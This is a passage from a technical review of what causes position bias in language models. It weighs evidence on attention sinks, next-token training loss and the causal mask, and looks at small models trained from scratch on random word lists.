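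The argument also doesn't separate the effect of the training task from the effect of the training text. Training pushes a model to match the frequencies in its text, but those frequencies come from how people write. McCoy and colleagues do not expect the training problem to explain every property of a model, and they left the effects of instruction tuning for later work.

A more specific argument is that a loss on every token gives a model more practice at using early tokens. In a text of T tokens, the token in position i is part of the input for T − i predictions. If the text has 2,048 tokens, the first is an input to 2,047 predictions and the one halfway through to 1,024. If the loss covered only the last token, every earlier token would be an input to only one scored prediction. The main evidence that the extra practice matters comes from attention sinks.

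### Why attention collects on the first tokens

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted to let a model process a conversation of unlimited length. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the conversation. The obvious way to save memory is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

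| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5158.07 |
| The first four and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Without the first four tokens, the model could no longer predict the text. Replacing them with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them, so the model depended on having tokens in those positions but very little on which tokens they were. In Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token of a text often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in all but the two lowest layers.

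Xiao and colleagues explain this by the softmax function, whose weights must add up to one. An attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in each layer) therefore has to put its attention somewhere, even when no earlier token is relevant. They argue that training most easily teaches heads to put this unneeded attention on the first tokens, because those are visible to all later ones.

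Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and ten other tokens a score of 0. The first token gets a weight of 0.94 and the others get about 0.006 each. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the model's calculation. Without the first token, the other ten get 0.1 each, about 16 times as much, and the head adds the average value vector of ten irrelevant tokens. If this happens in many heads at once, it can ruin the model's predictions.

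Xiao and colleagues attribute the visibility of the first tokens to the "autoregressive" nature of language modelling, but this visibility comes from the causal mask, not the loss.

The number of predictions that use each token does not explain why a sink usually forms on a single token. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the first token is an input to only one more prediction than the second. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, attribute the sink's position to the mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself and so makes it easy for later layers to recognise. The loss also plays a part, because the sink formed faster when they stopped training the model to make a prediction at the first position.

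Sinks also appear in models with neither a next-token loss nor a causal mask. Xiao and colleagues found that BERT concentrates attention on a separator token present in every input. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found sinks in an image generator, but the strongest sink was at the first position less than 0.1% of the time.

Softmax itself may create the tendency to form a sink. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analysed a simplified attention head that learns its scores and values together. They proved that with a standard classification loss, training gradually moves all the weight onto one token, even when spreading it out would work equally well. They found a similar tendency with a squared-error loss. The weight moves to the token that has a small advantage at the start of training. Nothing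 in the simplified model gives that advantage to the first position, so the reason sinks in language models form at the beginning of the sequence must lie in the loss or the mask.

### How the sink depends on training

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters from scratch on about 5 billion tokens of text. They counted an attention head as having a sink if one token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By the end of ordinary training, 18.18% of heads had a sink on the first token.

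The sink appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into a training run of 20,000. When the researchers used only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, repeated for the same number of steps, less than 1% of heads developed a sink. The causal mask was in place throughout, so it does not produce a sink without enough training.

The researchers then changed the text at the start of each training sequence:

| Start of the training sequences | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on a later token |
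|---|---|---|
| Random first token | 27.03% | not reported |
| Random second token | 20.99% | not reported |
| Random first and second tokens | 1.98% | 14.08% (second) |
| The same token always second | 0.00% | 69.03% (second) |
| The same token always third | 0.00% | 69.64% (third) |

The loss and the mask were the same in every row, so they alone do not fix the sink at the first position. A familiar token near the start attracts the sink even if one or two other tokens come before it. The text therefore affects where the sink forms, though not through any human preference for early items.

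Gu and colleagues also changed the loss by treating the first few tokens as a prefix that the model did not have to predict. With a prefix of five tokens, the sink appeared somewhere among those five instead of always on the first. This suggests that the loss influences the sink's position, but prefix training usually also changes the mask by letting the prefix tokens attend to one another.

A next-token loss does not make a sink inevitable. Gu and colleagues kept that loss and the causal mask but replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which weights each token separately, so the weights no longer have to add up to one. The share of heads with a sink fell to 0.44%, and the model predicted text slightly better than it did with softmax. In models with a billion parameters, the share fell from 45.11% to 2.46%. Testing such a model on shuffled label lists would show whether a preference for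 early items disappears along with the sink.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how a trained model produces its sink. Every query in GPT-2 includes a query bias, which is the same for all tokens. The first layer turns the positional encoding of the first position into a vector with three extremely large components. The weights that compute the keys then align these components with the query bias, so every later token gives the first position a high attention score.

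They checked this by altering the model as it processed 300 short texts. Normally, 56.3% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a text went to the first position. This fell to 1.7% when the researchers replaced the first position's encoding with the second's, but stayed at 56.1% when they erased the identity of the first token. GPT-2's sink therefore depends on position, not on which token is there.

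Other models lack one or another of these components and still form sinks, so training can evidently produce a sink in several ways. Ran-Milo and colleagues think models form sinks because the computation requires them. But they studied GPT-2 only after training, so their experiment doesn't show whether the next-token loss creates that requirement.

### Changing only the loss

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report the most direct test in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*. They trained the same eight-layer transformer with two different losses, holding the data, random seeds and causal mask constant.

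Each training sequence had 96 tokens and contained four pairs of symbols, each a key and a value, scattered among filler. The filler repeated a pattern of 24 symbols, with half of the symbols replaced at random. The sequence ended with a question that named one of the keys, and the model had to return the matching value. The researchers trained three models with a loss on the answer alone and three with that loss plus a next-token loss across the whole sequence.

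| Loss | Average attention on the first token | Highest average in any layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4.9% | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| Every position | 31.6% | 63.3% | 32.0% |

Both versions had the same mask, so the mask alone did not produce the sink. Rizwan and colleagues explain that a model trained at every position must make predictions even where it has nothing useful to attend to, and its attention has to go somewhere. A preliminary run fits this account. When they randomised only 15% of the filler, which made it easier to predict, the first token received 9.5% of the attention, compared with 43.8% when they randomised half.

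They compare the 31.6% with an even share of about 1%, but this is the wrong baseline for a model with a causal mask. The second token can see only two tokens, the third can see three, and so on. A model that attended equally to everything it could see would, on average, give the first token

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/96) / 95 ≈ 4.4%

of its attention. The models trained only on the answer, at 4.9%, therefore had practically no sink.

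A model whose attention had barely changed since the start of training would give almost the same figure. The answer-only models may be such a case, because they had much less to learn from. They saw 24,000 sequences with one scored prediction in each, whereas the others also had about 2.3 million next-token predictions. Gu and colleagues found that sinks appear only after enough training, so some of the difference may reflect the amount of training rather than the type of loss.

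The similar accuracy does not rule this out, because neither version had learned the task well. A model that returned any of the four values in the sequence would be right 25% of the time. A better comparison would train the answer-only models until they could solve the task. It would also measure attention from the final position separately, because in the last layer of an answer-only model, attention from any other position has no effect on the loss.

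The results also varied between runs. The three models trained at every position gave the first token 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of their attention, while the answer-only models all stayed close to 5%. In these tiny models, with about one million parameters each, a next-token loss made a large sink likely but not certain.

The evidence suggests that sinks form when softmax attention has to support predictions at many positions, so both the training objective and the architecture matter. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the objective produces the sink and the architecture does not, but both versions they compared used softmax, and Gu and colleagues removed the sink by replacing softmax while keeping the next-token loss.

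The comparison doesn't show whether the loss affects a preference for early items, because the researchers report only overall accuracy for the answer-only models, not accuracy by position. The models trained at every position were 10.9 points more accurate when the answer was near the beginning, but this gap varied by 16.5 points between runs. On sequences of 768 tokens, they were 15.2 points more accurate when the answer was near the end. The attention sink stayed on the first token at both lengths, so it doesn't determine which end of the input a model uses better.

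### From attention to choice

Even if next-token training produces sinks, it may not produce primacy bias. The sink usually sits on the first token of the prompt, ahead of Label 1, and within a single attention head it cannot favour one label over another. If s₁ and s₄₀ are the scores of two labels, softmax gives

weight on Label 1 / weight on Label 40 = exp(s₁ − s₄₀)

A stronger sink reduces the attention to every label by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio between the two weights.

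The sink seems to carry very little information through which it could affect the choice. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra key whose value was fixed at zero, so attending to it added nothing. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the model predicted text as well as before. The sink could still affect the choice indirectly through later layers, but we would then need to explain why that effect favours the top of the list.

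Xiao and colleagues explained where attention goes, not which option a model chooses. Later papers connected attention sinks to position effects more broadly. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) says they contribute to "position-dependent attention allocation". *LLM Biases* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, mentions them and the lost-in-the-middle pattern as examples of how an item's position can affect its influence. Neither connection shows that a sink makes a model choose the first label.

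Comparing models before and after fine-tuning gives a rough test. Gu and colleagues measured sinks in base and chat versions of the same four model families in which Raimondi and Gabbrielli measured how much accuracy improved when the correct label came first:

| Model | Heads with a sink: base → fine-tuned | Gain from correct label first: base → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% → 92.9% | 23 → 39 points |
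| Llama 2 13B | 91.7% → 90.9% | 38 → 16 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% → 98.9% | 16 → 26 points |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% → 88.3% | 36 → 29 points |

In the three Llama models, the share of heads with a sink hardly changed, but the gain rose in two and fell by more than half in the third. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups may have used different fine-tuned versions and because the gain also depends on how well a model follows instructions. Still, something other than the share of heads with a sink must have changed how these models used the list.

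Sinks are also more common than primacy bias. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) found that the first token still acted as a sink in several heads of a recent model, even after its developers added a separate sink. But in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most of the models tested chose items from every position in a list about equally often. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for early positions.

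The attention a model gives each option does not reliably predict its choice either. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of up to 160 numbered candidates in their main tests. With 80 candidates, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini both chose disproportionately from the front of the list, even though Llama spread its attention fairly evenly over the candidates and Phi gave more attention to the later ones. The preference for early candidates remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, so a preference for small numbers does not fully explain it. Lin and colleagues do not claim to have found the complete cause.

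Next-token training could favour early material without sinks. Saito, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Where is the answer?*, trained models further on documents and then asked about the facts without showing the documents again. The models answered less accurately when a fact appeared later in its document. Saito and colleagues attribute this to next-token training, because a model learns to produce a late fact from all the text before it, and a question does not supply that text. Replacing some input tokens with random ones during training reduced the problem, although the models still had to predict the same next tokens.

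This supports the idea that next-token training can give early material an advantage, but it concerns facts stored in a model's weights. The labels in the bank's list are all in the prompt, so the model does not have to recall them from training.

The variety of biases in current models is harder to reconcile with the next-token explanation. Ordinary chat models share this kind of pre-training, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the second of two summaries, and all nine models in Rupprecht and colleagues' survey experiment leaned towards the last answer. The shared loss cannot by itself explain why some models favour early items and others favour late ones. Primacy bias also does not seem to require a loss on every token of the input. T5 learned mainly by filling in missing stretches of text, yet its 3B version favoured early labels in Guo and Vosoughi's tests.

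## The case that the causal mask produces it

The third explanation is that the causal mask gives early tokens an advantage. The mask is part of the architecture, so it could do this even in an untrained model.

Morita rules out this possibility, arguing that a transformer without positional encoding is insensitive to order, but that is true only if the transformer has no causal mask. With a causal mask, a token's representation depends on its position even in a model with random weights and no positional encoding.

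### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model reads three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first position contains only the first token, and the second is an equal mix of the first two. The third position, where the model predicts the next token, is an equal mix of all three, so swapping the first two tokens would make no difference there.

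The second layer averages these mixtures instead of the original tokens. The first token is in all three mixtures, the second is in two and the third is in one. Their weights in the last position are now:

first token: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 11/18

second token: (1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 5/18

third token: (1/3) / 3 = 2/18

The last position takes 61% of its content from the first token and only 11% from its own, although each position always attended equally to all the positions it could see.

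Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry a position's own representation past each layer. If every layer mixes this representation equally with the attention output, two layers give the first, second and third tokens weights of about 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, which is a U-shape. The table continues both calculations to four layers, with the weights in the same order.

| Layers | Attention only | Equal mix with a residual connection |
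|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.56, 0.24, 0.20 |

When attention and the residual connection contribute equally to each layer's mix, the U-shape disappears by the fourth layer. The residual connection slows the drift towards the first token but doesn't stop it. If attention supplied only a tenth of the mix, the last token would stay ahead of the middle one for 22 layers. The shape therefore depends on both the number of layers and how much attention contributes at each one.

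### Convergence on the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the drift can occur even when attention is spread unevenly. They wrote each position's final representation as a weighted sum of transformed input tokens, with weights that add up to one. A token's influence on a position is its weight in that sum. Their main theorem is that in a model with a causal mask and only attention layers, the first token's influence on every position approaches one as the number of layers grows.

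Tracing a unit of influence backwards from the last position helps show why. At each layer, the unit moves to a token that its current position attends to, with probability equal to the attention weight. The mask allows it to stay put or move earlier, but never later. Once it reaches the first token, it stays there, because the first token attends only to itself.

The theorem assumes that the query and key weights are bounded, so softmax gives every visible token at least some minimum weight ε. A unit at position j or later then has a chance of at least (j − 1)ε of moving ahead of position j at each layer. After t layers,

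influence of position j and all later ones ≤ (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

In a text of 100 tokens with a minimum weight of 0.5%, positions 41 to 100 would lose at least a fifth of their influence at every layer. After 24 layers, they would have less than 0.5% of the total.

In practice the minimum can be far smaller, because softmax exponentiates the scores. If the highest score exceeds the lowest by 10, the smallest of 100 weights could be about 0.00000045. The theorem would then guarantee only that the influence of positions 41 to 100 halves within about 38,000 layers. The actual drift could be much faster, but we can't work out from the theorem how large it is in a model with a few dozen layers.

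Wu and colleagues proved similar results for two other masks. A sliding-window mask lets each token read only a fixed number of tokens immediately before it. This slows the convergence, but influence still ends up on the first token of the whole text. A prefix mask lets every position, including those in the prefix, read all of the first K tokens. Influence then converges on those K tokens as a group, with each keeping a share. If the whole label list were in the prefix, the mask would no longer give Label 1 an advantage over Label 40.

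Taken literally, the main theorem describes a model that could not work, because its last position would draw only on the first token and so contain no information about the labels or the customer's message. Large trained models don't behave this way, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem.

### The pull of positional encoding

Many positional encodings favour recent tokens, which works against the causal mask's bias towards early ones. Wu and colleagues first analysed a decay mask, which lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. In a single layer, a decay mask of strength m multiplies the weight of a token x places back by roughly e^(−mx).

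Over several layers, distant tokens regain some of this loss because they have more routes to the current position. With t + 1 layers, the number of routes from x places back is "t + x choose x", so

influence ∝ C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

up to factors that depend on the content. Influence is greatest at a distance of about

x = t / (e^m − 1)

With m = 0.1, the peak is about 219 tokens back in a 24-layer model and 447 tokens back in a 48-layer one. Adding layers therefore shifts influence towards earlier tokens, and a stronger decay shifts it towards later ones.

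The formula puts the peak at a fixed distance from the end of the prompt, not at the first token. In a prompt of 150 tokens, the 24-layer model would give the most influence to the beginning. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it would give the most to tokens around position 781. The same model could therefore favour the top of a short list and the lower part of a long one.

Many current models use rotary positional encoding, or RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Wu and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which the model uses only the slowest rotation, typically about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. A token's weight then falls roughly as exp(−cx²θ²), where x is its distance back in tokens, θ is the rotation per token and c is a constant. If c is 1, a token 1,000 places back loses only about 1% of its weight in a single layer. RoPE therefore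 favours recent tokens much less than a strong decay mask does, and additional layers again favour earlier tokens.

The theorems show that a causal mask can favour early tokens without any contribution from the training data. That is a narrower claim than the one in MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, which presented this work as the discovery of the "root cause" of position bias. The article also reported that training data contribute, as Wu and colleagues found when they trained small networks.

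### Influence before training

An untrained model offers a cleaner test of the architecture, since neither human writing nor a training loss has affected it. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Borun Chowdhury derived the influence of each position in such a model. Random queries and keys produce scores close to zero, so attention is almost even, as in the three-token example. Let x be a token's relative position in a long text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With H attention layers and no residual connections, its influence on the last position is

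influence(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

where 1 is the influence it would have if all positions counted equally. With one layer the result is 1 everywhere. The first tenth of the text holds 10% of the influence with one layer, 33% with two, 60% with three and 80% with four.

Residual connections let a route skip some of the attention layers. If attention supplies a share α of every layer's mix, the influence becomes a sum over the number of attention layers, r, that a route passes through:

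influence(x) = Σᵣ C(H, r) αʳ (1 − α)^(H−r) · (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r − 1)!

A route that skips every attention layer leads only from the last token to itself. This gives the last token an extra share of (1 − α)^H, which forms the right-hand side of the U.

Chowdhury describes the middle of the text as a "dead zone" whose influence is on the order of 1/(H − 1)!. That factor comes from the formula without residual connections. When residual connections are included, routes through a single attention layer give every position the same minimum influence. In a model with 24 layers and α = 0.05, this minimum is 0.37, and a token halfway through the text has an influence of about 0.55. The last token receives an extra 29% of the total. If α were 0.5, that extra share would be 0.000006%, and the right-hand side of the U would almost disappear. A pronounced U-shape in a deep model therefore requires attention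 to contribute little at each layer.

Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer language model, with its weights set at random. He gave it a text of 2,048 tokens and measured how strongly a small change to each token would affect the output at the last position. Plotted by position, the effect formed a U-shape, and its ranking of positions matched the formula's with a correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE hardly changed the curve, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector. Untrained versions of GPT-2 with 12 and 24 layers, which use a different positional encoding, also produced a U-shape.

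This is good evidence that the architecture gives the two ends of a text more influence before training. It is less clear how much of that effect remains afterwards. Chowdhury measured the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B on 200 texts and again found a U-shape. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 after. He takes this as a sign that ordinary training does not overcome the architecture. But the tenfold increase shows that training also had a large effect, and the text or the loss could have contributed to it.

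He also trained a new model for 100 steps and found that influence in the middle did not rise relative to the end. But those steps covered only about 200,000 tokens, a tiny part of normal pre-training, so they can't show what happens over longer training.

In another test, which bears more directly on lists, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without marking the boundaries. Influence rose sharply at each boundary in the trained model but not in the untrained one. He describes the U-shapes between boundaries as the same architectural pattern on a smaller scale. But the untrained model had the same mask and residual connections, so training must have created these U-shapes. If a label list in the middle of a prompt also has a peak of influence at its start, the mask alone would not explain it.

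Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that the mask also makes the first token statistically unusual. With random weights, attention at position i outputs an average of i roughly independent vectors, and averaging reduces their spread by a factor of √i. The output at the first position keeps its full spread, while the fourth has half and the hundredth has a tenth.

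They trained 12-layer models from scratch and rescaled the attention outputs to cancel this difference. Multiplying the output at position i by √(i/2048), where 2,048 was the maximum text length, almost eliminated attention sinks. This model predicted text about as well as the ordinary model, with a perplexity of 21.02 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 21.33. Multiplying by √i instead reduced the sinks without eliminating them.

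The two adjustments differ only by a constant factor of about 45, so each makes all positions equally variable. Their different results show that the overall strength of the attention output also matters. The experiment supports the idea that the mask's effect on the first token helps produce sinks, but Li, Tong and colleagues did not test whether their models favoured early items in a list.

### Influence in trained models

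In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk and colleagues tried to close the gap between Wu and colleagues' theorem and real models. Instead of assuming a fixed mix, they measured how much attention contributed at each layer:

attention's share = (size after + size of update − size before) / (2 × size after)

The sizes are the lengths of the vector before attention, the update that attention adds, and their sum. For example, if a vector of length 10 receives an update of length 2 and the sum has length 11, attention's share is (11 + 2 − 10)/22, or about 14%.

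They proved that three factors affect how much each token influences the last position. Each additional layer of masked attention shifts influence toward earlier tokens, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour recent tokens shift it toward later ones. The proofs assume that later positions attend, overall, to later tokens than earlier positions do, which held almost perfectly in the models they checked.

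They then calculated influence curves for ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and compared the curves with the measured effects of small changes to the input. The distance between two curves is how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other, as a fraction of text length. These are the distances for five of the models on texts of 256 tokens. ALiBi is a widely used form of decay mask.

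| Model | Encoding | Attention only | Equal mix | Measured mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW 7B | ALiBi | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| MPT 7B | ALiBi | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| BLOOM 176B | ALiBi | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | RoPE | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | RoPE | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance from real models was 0.62 with attention only (no residual connection), 0.60 with an equal mix and 0.09 with the measured mix. The small difference between the first two agrees with the three-token calculation, where the equal mix lost its U-shape by the fourth layer.

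The distances also show that influence in these trained models leaned towards the end of the text, although the curves were typically U-shaped. The attention-only calculation puts nearly all the influence on the first token, so its distance from the measured curve is roughly the average position of the measured influence. In all ten models, this average was between 58% and 66% of the way through the text.

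For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores, leaving only the mask and the decay with distance. The good fit therefore suggests that the meaning of the text has little effect on the average influence curve. The evidence from the RoPE models is weaker because the calculations for them used attention patterns from the trained models. For both types of model, attention's share at each layer also came from the trained model. Chowdhury objects that this makes it partly circular to call the result an effect of architecture.

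A further test avoids some of this difficulty. Herasimchyk and colleagues strengthened or weakened attention in six trained models. In all 24 comparisons, their theory correctly predicted whether influence at the beginning and end would rise or fall. This shows that the balance between attention and residual connections affects influence in trained models.

They also replaced Wu and colleagues' prediction of inevitable collapse with a condition. Later tokens keep some influence if the attention shares of infinitely many layers add up to a finite number; otherwise the first token ends up with all the influence. Any constant share, however small, therefore leads to collapse eventually. A real model has a finite number of layers, so the theorem doesn't determine which end it will favour.

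### Whether the bias is unavoidable

*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that every autoregressive model with a causal mask must have a primacy bias. It presents "impossibility theorems" for this, but they do not establish it.

The first problem is that their definition of primacy bias measures how much order matters, but not whether the model favours early or late items. They count a model as having the bias if reversing an input changes the probability of some output. A model that always chooses the last of two options will choose B when the order is A, B and A when the order is B, A. Reversing the list changes the probability of each answer by 100 percentage points, so a model with the strongest possible recency bias also counts as having the strongest possible "primacy bias".

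The direction of the bias is supposed to follow from a lemma about "positional privilege", the total attention that a token receives from itself and all later tokens, summed over the layers. With three tokens and one layer of even attention, the totals are 11/6, 5/6 and 2/6. The lemma states that privilege always falls from each position to the next. To prove it, Wu, Guo and Yiu subtract the later token's total from the earlier token's and keep only the attention the earlier token receives before the later one appears. This treats all subsequent tokens as giving equal attention to both, but their assumptions don't require that.

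If every token attends only to itself, all the totals are equal and the lemma fails. Their assumptions exclude this exact case by requiring some attention to an earlier token, but a small change satisfies them:

| | Attention to token 1 | Attention to token 2 | Attention to token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| From token 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

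Token 2 now has more privilege than token 1. Softmax can't give a visible token a weight of exactly zero, but replacing the zeros with very small weights gives the same ranking. The weaker claim that the first token never receives less total attention than the last is true, because the first token must give all its attention to itself and the last token receives attention only from itself. This doesn't determine the order of the labels in between.

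The first theorem, on primacy bias, hardly uses the lemma. If reversing the input never changed the output, the proof goes, the output would not depend on position, which contradicts the paper's further assumption that the output depends on both content and position. The proof therefore assumes its own conclusion, that order matters. The same reasoning would apply to a model that reads in both directions and uses positional encoding, so the causal mask plays no essential part.

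The proof also does not show that the reordered inputs mean the same thing, so it establishes order-dependence at most. A model that distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" depends on order, but that does not make it biased.

Their second theorem concerns anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a later estimate. They argue that because a question attends to an earlier number, the answer must contain information about that number. But later layers can discard information, or cancel it out. Their estimate of the minimum makes the problem clear. For a typical model with 32 layers, they calculate that the answer must contain at least

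32 × 0.05 × 2 = 3.2 nats

of information about the number (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). A yes-or-no answer can contain at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information about anything. They call the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it can't be a lower bound for every answer if some answers cannot hold that much information.

Wu, Guo and Yiu also tested anchoring in 12 language models, placing an irrelevant number in one of eight sentences. The results fitted an exponential decline in the number's effect from the first sentence to the last (R² = 0.89), which is evidence that early numbers had more effect in that task. But they did not compare models with and without a causal mask, so the experiment doesn't identify the mask as the cause. The models also gave estimates instead of choosing from a list.

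### From influence to a choice

The better-supported results, from Wu et al.'s theorem to the measurements on trained models, all concern influence on a hidden state or on the output as a whole, not preference for a label. Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. both leave open how influence relates to a model's performance on retrieval tasks, and choosing from a list is less directly connected to influence than retrieval is.

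Influence measures how much a small change to a label affects the output, but not whether the change makes the model more or less likely to choose that label. Suppose a model multiplies its rating of each option by the option's influence, which is 1.2 for the first and 1 for the second. If both ratings are +1, the scores are 1.2 and 1, and the model chooses the first option. If both ratings are −1, the scores are −1.2 and −1, and it chooses the second.

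Yin and colleagues found this reversal in models choosing between paint colours. Unequal influence is one possible explanation, but they did not measure influence. The example does show that greater influence for early items need not produce a general preference for them.

The position of the list within the prompt also matters. The strongest theoretical results concern the first token of the prompt, which usually comes before Label 1. Label 1 can still have an advantage over Label 40, but its size depends on what comes before and after the list. For an untrained model with 24 layers and α = 0.05, Chowdhury's formula gives these values:

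| Length of prompt | Label 1 at token | Label 40 at token | Influence of Label 1 | Influence of Label 40 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 400 | 1.69 | 0.42 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 700 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 1.9 |

The first row is closer to the 2023 prompts, where the labels came before the text and the question. If the mask were the main cause of ChatGPT's bias, a long instruction before the list should weaken that bias. But a trained model's attention is very uneven, and the model may also respond to the start of the list, as Qwen2-0.5B did to the boundaries between excerpts.

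The causal mask does not seem necessary for primacy bias, since T5 3B favoured early labels without one. Something else, such as the model's training data, must be able to produce the same preference.

The mask is also not sufficient to produce a preference for early items, because several chat models favour the last item. Differences in positional encoding and attention shares might explain why some models favour early items and others late ones, but they explain less well why GPT-4o-mini's preference changed direction between experiments. Those experiments differed in prompt length, prompt layout and the material being judged, but the mask was the same.

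## Models trained from scratch on controlled data

Commercial chat models combine human text, a next-token loss and a causal mask, so researchers can't tell from their answers alone which of these causes the bias toward early items. They can separate the three by training small models on artificial data. A model that has never seen human writing should not show the bias if models inherit it from people. If the causal mask fixes the direction of the bias, changing where the useful material appears in the training data should not reverse it.

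### Recalling lists of random words

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random weights. The training data for each task were 100,000 lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns, so the order of the nouns did not reflect how people order things.

In the free-recall task, the model read a list of 64 words and then had to write them all out in any order. The researchers randomly shuffled the words in the target answers, using ten different orders per list, so the targets did not favour any position. All three models learned to recall nearly every word, and they tended to start at the beginning of the list and move forward one word at a time.

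Salvatore and colleagues call this a primacy effect, because people also tend to start recalling from the beginning of a list. The models recalled words from every position almost perfectly, so the effect was not a difference in accuracy. But choosing which of 64 equally good answers to write first is closer to choosing a label than an accuracy test is. The words also had no numbers beside them, so a preference for small numbers can't explain the result.

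The training targets did not favour starting at the top of the list, because each position supplied the first target word equally often. The best prediction would therefore give every word a probability of 1/64, or about 1.6%. The models' actual preference for the top may have been slight, because always writing the most probable word makes a small difference in probability look large.

Starting at the top and going in order could also help a model avoid repeating or missing words in a long answer. This benefit does not apply when a model has to name only one label, so the experiment does not show that these models would choose Label 1.

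### Adding a demand for the latest words

The second task, called running span, required the model to recall only the last few words. A marker after the list gave the number to recall, chosen at random from one to seven. The last word was therefore part of every answer, the seventh from last was part of one answer in seven, and earlier words were never needed. Models trained on this task recalled the latest words best, as expected from the training data.

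The researchers then trained models on both tasks together. After each list, the model had to recall the last few words and then the whole list. When the two GPT-2 models recalled the whole list, their accuracy now formed a U-shape, higher for words at the start and end than for those in the middle. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but started from the beginning of the list on some trials and from the end on others.

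The training data explain only the right-hand side of this U-shaped curve. In the combined task, the models had to recall the last word of each list twice on average, and the seventh from last 1.14 times. They had to recall the first word and the middle words exactly once each, yet the GPT-2 models recalled the first words better. Neither human ordering habits nor extra practice with early words can explain this true primacy effect. Perhaps the models already had an advantage for early words in free recall, but it became visible only when a second task made them less accurate.

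Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern in a task closer to ordinary text prediction. Each model read 64 random symbols, then saw a short stretch of the same sequence and had to predict the symbols that came next. Accuracy was close to its ceiling whether the stretches came equally from all parts of the sequence or mostly from the end. When each trial included one stretch of each kind, the GPT-2 models again produced a clear U-shape and Llama a much shallower one. This difference between the models fits the trend Li and colleagues found in English document tests, where the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had the largest gap between positions, 6.8 points.

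Salvatore and colleagues conclude that "lost in the middle" is an adaptation to training that requires a model to use information from anywhere in the input, and recent information especially often. Their experiments show that these two demands are enough to produce the pattern in small models. They did not measure how often ordinary pre-training text makes each demand, so it is uncertain whether large models acquire the pattern in the same way.

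### What the comparison with T5 shows

The researchers also trained a recurrent network and T5 on free recall to find out whether the architecture mattered. The recurrent network, which reads a list one word at a time, recalled the first words almost perfectly and later ones less well, and it usually began its answer with the first word. T5's accuracy was flat across the list, and it was about equally likely to begin its answer with any word in the list.

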